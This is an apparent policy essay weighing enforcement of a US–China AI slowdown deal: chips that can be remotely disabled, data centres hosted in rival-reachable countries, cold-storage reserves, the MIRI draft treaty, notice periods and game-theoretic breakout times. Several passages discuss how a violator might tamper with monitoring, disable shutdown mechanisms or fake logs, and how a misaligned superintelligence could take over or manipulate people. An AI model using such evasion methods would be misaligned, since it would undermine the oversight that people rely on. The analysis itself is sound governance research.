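### How each side could destroy the other's chips

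Plan A addresses the overhang with *mutually assured compute destruction*, in which each side can destroy or disable the chips the other has installed since the deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, described two ways to do this in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

One way is to design the chips to run only while they receive coded messages from the rival. American chips would need messages from China, and Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. Either government could shut down the other's chips by stopping its messages. This would hurt nobody, but engineers might find a way around it.

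The other way is to put the new data centers where their owner can't defend them. The United States would build its data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would try to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips so the United States couldn't take them. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. Kokotajlo suggests using both methods, since people who distrust the technical one may trust the physical one.

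Kokotajlo, a member of the Plan A team, argues that putting the data centers farther from the rival would be more dangerous. The two sides might fight over them, one side might manage to hold on to its own, or they might decide that destroying the chips wasn't worth the trouble. Keeping the data centers at home could be even worse. If China had to fire missiles at Northern Virginia to stop an American program, he thinks a world war could easily follow.

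Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate AI. Under Plan A, the two sides would instead agree on the means of destruction beforehand and build them into the chips and the sites.

Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats them as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could take their place, and that many would want to. A host would get investment and the power to wreck the data centers itself. That might persuade Mongolia to accept, but the United States and China would have to worry about one more government destroying the data centers.

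### What each side would have left

According to Forethought, each side's share of the compute in cold storage would be the same as its share of the world's compute before the deal. The table combines those shares, and the 2040 shares given earlier, with the 10,000-fold growth in total compute. In the table, the world's compute before the deal is 100 units, and cold storage is assumed to hold the same amount.

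| | In cold storage | In operation in 2040 | Reduction after a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 (80%) | 350,000 (35%) | 4,375-fold |
| China | 8 (8%) | 200,000 (20%) | 25,000-fold |
| Rest of the world | 12 (12%) | 450,000 (45%) | 37,500-fold |
| World | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000-fold |

While the deal lasts, the United States has 1.75 times as much compute as China. After a collapse, it has ten times as much.

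The stored chips would still be a large reserve. Hamamoto's figures imply that the world would have chips equal to about 280 million H100s when the deal began. America's 80 percent share would be more than a hundred times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The amount to be stored isn't settled, though. The member of the Plan A team describes cold storage only as holding a lower, less frightening quantity of chips that reflects the balance of power before the deal.

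Under the AI Futures Project's rule, ten times the compute makes development five times as fast. This gives an estimate of how the change in ratio would affect a race. Suppose the United States would need a year to reach superintelligence with its pre-deal chips, and both countries use the same algorithms and start on the same day in 2040.

| Chips available | United States finishes after | China finishes after | American lead |
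|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep everything | 25 hours | 37 hours | 12 hours |
| Both have only cold storage | 1 year | 5 years | 4 years |

As before, the times in hours leave out slow experiments. If those added two months to both countries' times, the American lead in the first row would still be 12 hours. In the second row, under Gan's weaker estimate of what extra compute achieves, China would finish after a little over three years instead of five, which is still far behind the United States.

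Destroying the newer chips wouldn't fully return both sides to where they were before the deal, because they would still know the algorithms published in the meantime and could keep copies of their models. Plan A would pause AI in 2035 at about the level of the best human experts in every field. In the team's scenario of an unrestrained race, AI goes from that level to superintelligence within months. If the deal collapsed after 2035 and both sides had stored their best models, the one year shown in the table might shrink to a few months.

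The destruction would also have to be almost complete. After 10,000-fold growth in compute, one in every 10,000 newer chips would together provide as much compute as all the stored chips in the world. A government that saved a tiny fraction of its data centers could have a decisive advantage over rivals that had honestly gone back to their stored chips.

### Whom the threat deters

Suppose China leaves the deal to win a race. If the United States then destroys China's newer chips and loses its own, it suffers an economic disaster, but its advantage in compute grows to ten to one, which improves its chances in the race. China therefore has good reason to believe the threat to destroy its chips.

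If the United States left the agreement instead, China could respond in the same way, but that would turn a race it might lose by half a day into one it would probably lose by years. Forethought also concludes that destroying the chips would probably reduce China's chances of winning. So the plan deters China better than it deters the United States, though an American government would also have a lot to lose.

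China might destroy the chips anyway if it cared more about gaining time than about winning. If the United States had secretly started a few days early, China would have almost no chance of catching up while both sides kept their chips. Destroying the chips would give China months to negotiate, sabotage the American program or threaten war. A government that expected to lose a fast race should prefer a slower one if it thought it could make good use of the extra time.

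Negotiators could make China's threat more believable by letting China keep a larger share of the stored chips. If China kept 40 units to America's 80, its compute disadvantage after a collapse would be about the same as during the deal. But the United States would then be worse off after a collapse than if it had never signed, so it might refuse.

### Detecting and stopping a breach in time

Forethought doubts that a government would discover a secret intelligence explosion soon enough to stop it. A careful violator would tamper with the monitoring equipment before starting, then keep copying its improved models and methods to a safe place. Even if the rival destroyed the data centers halfway through, the violator could continue from the copies and start the next race with a lead.

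The monitoring would also have to withstand attack by millions of AI systems as capable as human experts. Forethought suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, but admits that this would be awkward because the people improving it need to look for them.

Kokotajlo relies mainly on openness. Under Plan A, logs of the work in research data centers would appear on a public website as the work happened. If government auditors came once a month instead, a company could wait for them to leave and then work unobserved for a month. Rival companies would also read the logs and would readily point out anything dangerous.

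This should work well against a company that takes risks openly, but less well against the violator Forethought describes, which would publish false logs. The problem doesn't arise if a rival leaves the agreement openly.

Even when everyone can see what a rival is doing, they may disagree about how dangerous it is. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show both sides that missiles are coming. Warning of an intelligence explosion might depend on experts who often disagree. Kokotajlo accepts this point. The AI Futures Project's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something that turns out to be very dangerous.

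A government that decides to act still has to destroy the chips. Forethought imagines a violator that has secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism and flies in troops to defend its data centers. As a precaution, Forethought suggests banning a country's armed forces from anywhere near the state that hosts that country's chips.

A third power would be harder to deal with. If Europe caught up with the leaders, it might put some of its data centers where the United States could destroy them and the rest where China could. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy the second group, but China and Europe could secretly plan an intelligence explosion together. Kokotajlo expects complicated negotiations over who can destroy whose chips, and thinks they could plausibly fail.

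These delays matter more the later the deal collapses. In 2033, when a year's worth of AI development might take two weeks, a government that needed three days to detect a breach and destroy the chips could still prevent most of that development. In 2040, three days would probably be too long, unless slow experiments stretched the intelligence explosion to weeks or months.

### Fear of retaliation works against the plan

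Forethought is most concerned that governments could destroy the chips but would choose not to. The United States doesn't launch nuclear weapons at Russia because Russia would retaliate. By the same logic, the United States wouldn't destroy China's data centers, because China would then destroy America's. Fear of retaliation prevents nuclear war, but in Plan A it would discourage the response that is supposed to keep both sides in the deal.

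Responding would require enormous destruction. Forethought points out that governments would have to destroy the chip factories as well as the chips, or the violator could soon replace its chips. They would also have to destroy the robots that could rebuild the factories. Plan A would keep these factories and robots in special zones within easy reach of the rival.

In the Plan A story, AI and robots do about 85 percent of all work by value in 2035, and fees on chips and robots fund payments of about $1 million a year to every American adult. A president who triggered the destruction would end most of the country's production and most of its people's income. The authors say they are uncertain about these figures, and with a smaller boom, less production and income would be lost. But Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and expects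 far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

Kokotajlo agrees that destroying the chips would have a huge cost, and considers this an advantage because governments would do it only to stop something they feared even more. If it were cheap, they might threaten it in every trade dispute.

Asked whether a government might call the others' bluff, Kokotajlo described a scenario in which a new American president who favors AI takes office after the deal has worked for several years. By then, researchers have made real progress on safety, and American companies say they can build superintelligence safely. Other governments aren't convinced, but they think it will probably be fine and are unwilling to wreck the world economy to stop it, so the United States goes ahead.

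Kokotajlo thinks this would still be much better than an unrestrained race. The world would have had several more years to prepare, and other governments would let the United States continue only if the danger looked fairly small. This is a fair defense of Plan A as a whole, but in making it Kokotajlo concedes much of Forethought's objection. The threat would deter an exit that looked catastrophic but might not deter one that looked only risky, and a government that wanted to leave would have a strong incentive to make the risk look small.

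The threat of destruction has one advantage over the threat to restart. In Gan's model, a government that expects a race to end in catastrophe may refuse to restart. Such a government is the most likely to destroy the chips, because that would hold back the rival's program without adding a second one. A government less worried about catastrophe would be more willing to restart. Governments between these two would carry out neither threat, because they are too worried to race but not worried enough to destroy their own economies.

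### Smaller steps and other reasons to use the threat

*Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they lead to destruction. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it but Chinese regulators don't, so the American president telephones Xi Jinping and they argue until they reach a compromise. *Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose, would welcome a better idea, and thought even this arrangement was better than no deal.

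Withholding the coded messages could be a smaller step. If each message kept the chips running for only a day, a government could stop sending them for a week and resume after its rival backed down. If the rival responded in kind, both sides would lose a week's use of their chips but keep the chips themselves. The decision would also be easier, because the chips would stop unless somebody chose to keep them running. This would not work against a violator that had already disabled the mechanism.

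Either side might also use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The critique suggests that China could cause a collapse if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. The United States would be tempted because a collapse would restore its tenfold advantage in compute. Kokotajlo again answers that the high cost would deter misuse, but a cost high enough to do that would also make governments slower to act in a real emergency.

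Friedman warns that vulnerability does not necessarily produce stability. Nuclear powers hide submarines at sea so that they can retaliate after an attack, while Plan A would deliberately leave data centers exposed. A country would gain less by striking first than this comparison suggests, because its rival could still cut off the messages to the attacker's data centers after losing its own. The greater danger is that a government expecting to lose its chips soon might use them for an intelligence explosion first.

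### Would China sign?

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that a deal would suit China because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Kokotajlo is less sure that Chinese leaders see it this way, since they probably don't worry much about losing control of AI and probably expect to overtake the United States in the long run. He thinks they would want a deal if they came to fear losing control, or if they realized that America's advantage in chips would keep the United States ahead until superintelligence arrived.

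According to the critique, they are unlikely to reach that conclusion. It estimates the American lead at about eight months and notes that China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies. The Plan A author replied that whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States might become more eager for one if China caught up.

The terms would be good for China. It would have 20 percent of a vastly larger stock of chips while the deal lasted. If the deal collapsed, it would return to its old disadvantage in compute, but with the latest algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Forethought fears that China's strength in manufacturing could then make it dominant, and American negotiators might object for the same reason. But Forethought thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would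 increase the risk of Chinese dominance.

Both sides would also have to agree on how many chips China had before the deal. This would be difficult because even the Chinese government may not know where all the smuggled chips are. If it couldn't account for them, the United States might suspect China of keeping a second, secret reserve.

### The chance of a breakdown

One team member puts the chance of a secret project overtaking the deal, or being on course to do so, at around 20 percent. The same person considers breakdown the bigger and more neglected risk, and reported a co-author's estimate of a 50 percent chance that a slowdown would collapse or seriously degrade within ten years.

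If a breakdown were equally likely every year, a 50 percent chance over ten years would mean about 7 percent a year. About 19 percentage points of the 50 would fall in the first three years and 31 in the next seven, so most of the risk would come after 2033, when the overhang would already be large.

The estimate also includes cases where the deal weakens gradually. Inspectors might lose access to a few sites, or regulators might approve one doubtful project after another. Mutually assured compute destruction works poorly against this kind of decline, because no single step would seem to justify destroying the economy.

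The team member accepts that if governments hadn't prepared to remove the chips, building them up could leave the world in more danger than no slowdown.

### Adding safer models to cold storage

Plan A suggests a way that could reduce the losses from destroying newer chips. During the deal, the two sides could add safer models to cold storage, including models that need much more computing power than the most efficient designs. They could also store many specialized chips, each with one of these models built into its hardware. Such a chip would run only that model, so nobody could use it to train a more dangerous one.

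If the agreement collapsed, each side would have plenty of AI for running hospitals, factories and government offices, but no more chips for training than it had before the deal. People would lose less, so governments might be more willing to carry out their threat. The specialized chips would also avoid the basic problem with most reserves, which help a state respond to a rival's exit but also let it reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

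They would avoid it only if the built-in models were bad at AI research. Millions of copies of a model as good as an expert researcher could still invent better algorithms and plan experiments for the ordinary chips in storage, even though their own chips couldn't train anything. Inspectors would have to test what the models could do before the two sides made the chips, because nobody could change the models afterward.

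## Agreements that leave the parties no reserve

Under Plan A, a state whose rival leaves still has its chips in cold storage. Under the MIRI draft treaty, the remaining states would instead take away the leaver's means of training, and the draft has no plan for them to resume training themselves. The draft dates from November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) put it forward again the following May.

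### What a leaver would have to give up

A member could withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to show the others that it couldn't build or run dangerous AI after leaving. It would hand over its advanced chipmaking equipment and every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, or destroy them under supervision.

Other parts of the draft would make the handover easier. Members would have to gather their clusters into declared sites within 120 days of the agreement's start, partly so that others could find and disable the chips in an emergency. The agreement's Executive Council could limit the number of AI chips made each year, to stop a member from building up a stock before it left. Even sales of chipmaking machines between members would need approval, because a country might join, build a chip industry and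 then withdraw. Restrictions on research would leave a departing member with fewer new training methods to use.

Members would still have something close to a reserve, because they would keep the chips that served their customers. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down all AI chips, which would lengthen everyone's breakout time, but weren't convinced it was worth the loss of AI services. If China left and refused to give up its chips, American companies would still have the hardware to resume training, although the agreement would forbid it.

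### Seizure and force instead of a restart

A state that gave up its chips and chipmaking equipment would probably be years away from a dangerous capability. A state that wanted to win a race would presumably refuse to give them up, but its refusal would at least be a warning to the other parties, because a government leaving the agreement for other reasons would have less need to keep the chips.

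The remaining members would respond with trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans, and could appeal to the UN Security Council. If these measures failed, they could sabotage the departing member's AI program, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. Abecassis, one of the draft's co-authors, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it to alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat.

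A state can wait longer to use force than to restart training. In the timeline of state B's exit, state A had to order a restart by July 1, 2030, to be training before B caught up. An attack on B's data centers could stop B from reaching the dangerous capability on May 1, 2031, even if it came shortly before that date. A would therefore have up to ten more months for sanctions and diplomacy, though waiting would give B time to copy its models and strengthen its defenses.

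A's threat to attack is most believable when B is a smaller country without nuclear weapons. The draft's precedents for military action are Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025, and neither had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. It faced sanctions but kept its program, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences weren't enough to stop it. The United States and China are the countries best able to win an AI race, and both have large nuclear arsenals, so the threat is least believable against the two countries whose exit would matter most.

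The draft's rules would also give less protection in that case. Members promise not to retaliate against justified attacks on dangerous AI projects, but a state that had left would no longer be bound by this. The Executive Council would start with only the United States and China as members and could act only if both agreed, so either could block a decision against itself while it remained a member. However, the draft allows any member to act alone if it has credible evidence of a dangerous project.

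### Is a longer breakout time worth it?

The main argument for leaving the parties no reserve is that it gives everyone more time. In the first comparison of states with and without reserves, B reached the dangerous capability twenty months later when neither side had a reserve than when both did. A party that left the agreement and also had to replace its chip factories would take much longer.

The terms could also deter governments that would not be deterred by a rival's restart. A new government might leave the agreement because it wanted its AI industry to grow, even if that meant a race. Under the MIRI draft, it would have to give up the chips its companies already used to serve customers, or face sanctions and possibly an attack. Either outcome would do serious harm to a country that depended on AI, whoever won the race.

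Critics can object that a state that obeyed the rules would have no AI capacity in reserve to match a rival that broke them. If sanctions failed and its leaders were unwilling to use force, the state would have to either let its rival advance or break the agreement too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

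The basic argument for leaving no reserve is that building superintelligence first wouldn't help. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) contrasts nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over its enemies, with a misaligned superintelligence, which would kill everyone, including its builder. If that is right, a country that restarted AI development because a rival had done so would only add a second project that could kill everyone. But a government that thought it had a good chance of controlling superintelligence would see a restart as protection, and would be reluctant to sign an agreement that ruled it out.

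#### Countries outside the agreement

A country that never joined could also take advantage of the members' restraint. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Under the draft, members would therefore deny chips and chipmaking equipment to nonmembers, and would apply the same sanctions and threat of force to any nonmember that tried to build superintelligence. Countries that joined could keep using AI chips, which would be a good reason to join.

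This plan is more convincing than the plan for an American or Chinese exit. Both great powers would want to stop the outsider, and companies in a few countries control most of the chip supply chain. The plan would work less well if chips had spread more widely before the agreement.

#### Knowledge that nobody can confiscate

If a state left the agreement, its researchers and models would be harder to remove than its chips. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than the draft agreement would allow, and anyone could download many of them. The draft would limit further training of such models to 10²³ operations, but a state that left could ignore that limit once it had enough chips.

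Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them and keep track of their jobs. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as an international center founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists. Dispersing them would slow a restart, though they would keep their knowledge. In the earlier example, a company that had lost its researchers needed nine months to restart instead of one.

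Scher calls enforcing a research ban a "question mark". Enforcement would become harder if AI systems did the research, because inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was using existing models to develop better ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't obviously good enough for this to matter much, but models have become far more capable since.

Scher also worries that governments would hide chips before inspectors arrived. The United States and China might each set some aside, recruit a few of their best scientists and start a secret project, each suspecting the other of doing the same. A ban on reserves could then leave both sides with secret reserves, which would be more alarming than ones inspectors could see.

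### Giving the other side time to rebuild

A state without a reserve could still respond in time if its rival had to give enough notice before leaving. Finke's recommended four months may be too short, because Finke chose that period with an outsider's data center in mind, not the time members would need to rebuild.

Suppose A needs 12 months to restart. It can begin rebuilding when B announces its exit, but neither side may train until B's withdrawal takes effect. B has a reserve and is ready to train that day. The table is a new calculation based on Gan's catch-up times of 8.61 months after a one-year pause and 5.74 months after a two-year pause.

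| Notice period | Example | A's time to decide if B resumes training after one year | A's time to decide if B resumes training after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exit without warning | 3.4 months too late | 6.3 months too late |
| 3 months | New START | 0.4 months too late | 3.3 months too late |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal | 0.6 months | 2.3 months too late |
| 6 months | START (1991) | 2.6 months | 0.3 months too late |
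| 12 months | MIRI draft | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |

With four months' notice, A would have less than three weeks to decide after a one-year pause. After a two-year pause, A would be too late to start training before B caught up, even if it decided at once. With twelve months' notice, A could take more than five months to decide and still start training before B caught up.

A notice period helps only if B could otherwise have resumed training sooner. If B also needed 12 months to restart, it would have to wait a year to train whatever the agreement required. Notice is therefore most useful to a state that has no reserve when its rival has one. Governments in that position also have the strongest reason to build reserves of their own.

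Notice also has a better effect on breakout times than a faster restart does. After a two-year pause, A could gain eight months by cutting its restart time from 12 months to four, or by getting eight months' notice from B. Either would leave A about 1.7 months to decide. But the faster restart would bring A's own breakout eight months closer, while the notice would delay B's by eight months.

B might ignore the notice period if it thought a few months' lead would be decisive. It would then violate the agreement while inspectors still had a right to visit its data centers, so the other parties would probably find out quickly. But a state that needed a year to rebuild its AI capacity could do little with the warning except impose sanctions or use force.

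A long notice period would also delay members that needed to respond to an outsider. If the outsider built its data center in four months, members bound by twelve months' notice would have to wait another eight before they could train. Finke wouldn't include a right to withdraw if no such outsider existed. The MIRI draft can safely set a longer period only if its controls keep chips away from nonmembers.

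### Making the agreement more valuable

Another approach is to give the weaker state more to lose by leaving. In Gan's model, that state normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The agreement could require both states to do the same safety research and let inspectors check that they did. If either left, the weaker state would go back to its own, slower program.

In the simulation, this lowers the chance of catastrophe during and after a three-year pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent chance used in the game about B's choice, which raises the value of a pause from 2.5 to 2.6. That small increase extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because B has less to gain by cheating and both sides are willing to pay more for inspections.

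The same change would make it easier for A to deter B from leaving openly. A would need about a 27 percent chance of responding in time, instead of 32 percent.

B's catch-up time stays the same, so matched research doesn't help A restart any faster. In the model, it also doesn't speed up either side's breakout. In reality it might speed up breakout slightly, since safety researchers would keep their skills and could move to capability work after an exit.

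The benefit could be larger if AI developed more slowly. Gan also tests a case in which the most dangerous stage of development takes 36 months instead of 18. In that case, the chance of catastrophe after a three-year pause is 10.3 percent, mostly because of the weaker state's poorer safety work. Matching the research reduces it to 1.5 percent. The benefit disappears if checking the research costs too much. In Gan's main example, inspections could become about 27 percent more expensive before matching the research no longer made the agreement last longer.

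### Freezing chips and improving software

A's response window shrinks in Gan's model because both sides keep adding chips. If we set that growth to zero in Gan's equations, B needs about 15 months to catch up, no matter when it leaves. A state that needs 12 months to restart would then have about three months to decide, even without notice. With growing chip stocks, it would have no time to decide, even if B left on the first day of the pause.

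Forethought suggests freezing hardware but letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments would ban new computing capacity and chip factories. If the agreement collapsed in 2040, developers would have roughly the chips they started with, instead of Plan A's enormous overhang.

Each permitted advance would still bring a party that later left the agreement closer to the dangerous capability. If reaching that capability would take a year with the frozen chips, and the two sides had jointly made half of that progress before B left, B would need only six more months. Neither side could take back the shared advances, whereas an enemy can destroy new data centers.

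Better software could also leak to secret projects. To reduce this risk, Forethought suggests stronger security and software methods that work well only on very large numbers of chips or on the specialized hardware of approved projects. It also accepts that developers would have less computing power for the safer methods that Plan A's extra chips would allow.

Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but prefers to begin with software because switching to chips later would be easier than the reverse. If the software proved too dangerous, governments could build more chips. If they began with chips and found no reliable way to destroy them after a breach, they would have to persuade companies to give up extremely valuable data centers while the agreement was still working. The argument is reasonable for chips, but a dangerous algorithm would also be hard to give up once it had spread.

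The MIRI draft would restrict both chips and research, which does more to lengthen breakout times but gives up more of AI's benefits.

### Defenses against a rival's AI

A could also prepare to withstand whatever B might do with its lead. For example, it could secure the computers that run its power grid, banks and armed forces, and prepare for engineered diseases. These measures wouldn't help A train a frontier model, so they would leave its breakout time almost unchanged. They would also protect A against outsiders and secret violations, even if nobody detected the threat.

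Gan's payoffs can show how good the defenses would have to be. In the original game, B gains all the control over advanced AI if it advances and A waits. Suppose instead that A's defenses let it keep part of that control. The table assumes that the defenses don't change the chance of catastrophe or the outcome of a race, which is worth 1.0 to each side. Staying in the pause is worth 2.5.

| Control A keeps if it waits | B's payoff if A waits | A's payoff if it waits | B's best choice if A can restart in time | B's best choice if A can't restart |
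|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 0.6 | Stay | Leave |
| 10% | 2.9 | 0.9 | Stay | Leave |
| 15% | 2.7 | 1.1 | Leave | Leave |
| 25% | 2.4 | 1.4 | Stay | Stay |

If A can keep more than about 22 percent of the control, B has no reason to leave, even if A has no reserve. Defenses that let A keep less than that could backfire if A does have a reserve. For example, if A could keep 15 percent, it would rather wait than race, so B would no longer believe A's threat to restart, and B would still gain enough from its lead to make leaving worthwhile.

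Scher and colleagues doubt that defenses could be good enough against superintelligence. Some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than the defenses against them. Other weaknesses could eventually be fixed, but AI might learn to exploit them first. A superintelligence might also invent weapons or methods of manipulation that nobody had prepared for.

These are strong objections to relying on defenses forever, but they apply less to the first months after an exit, when B's models might be only somewhat better than A's. If A's defenses held during that time, A would have longer to rebuild, negotiate or organize sanctions. Even then, the defenses wouldn't remove the danger that B would lose control of its own AI.
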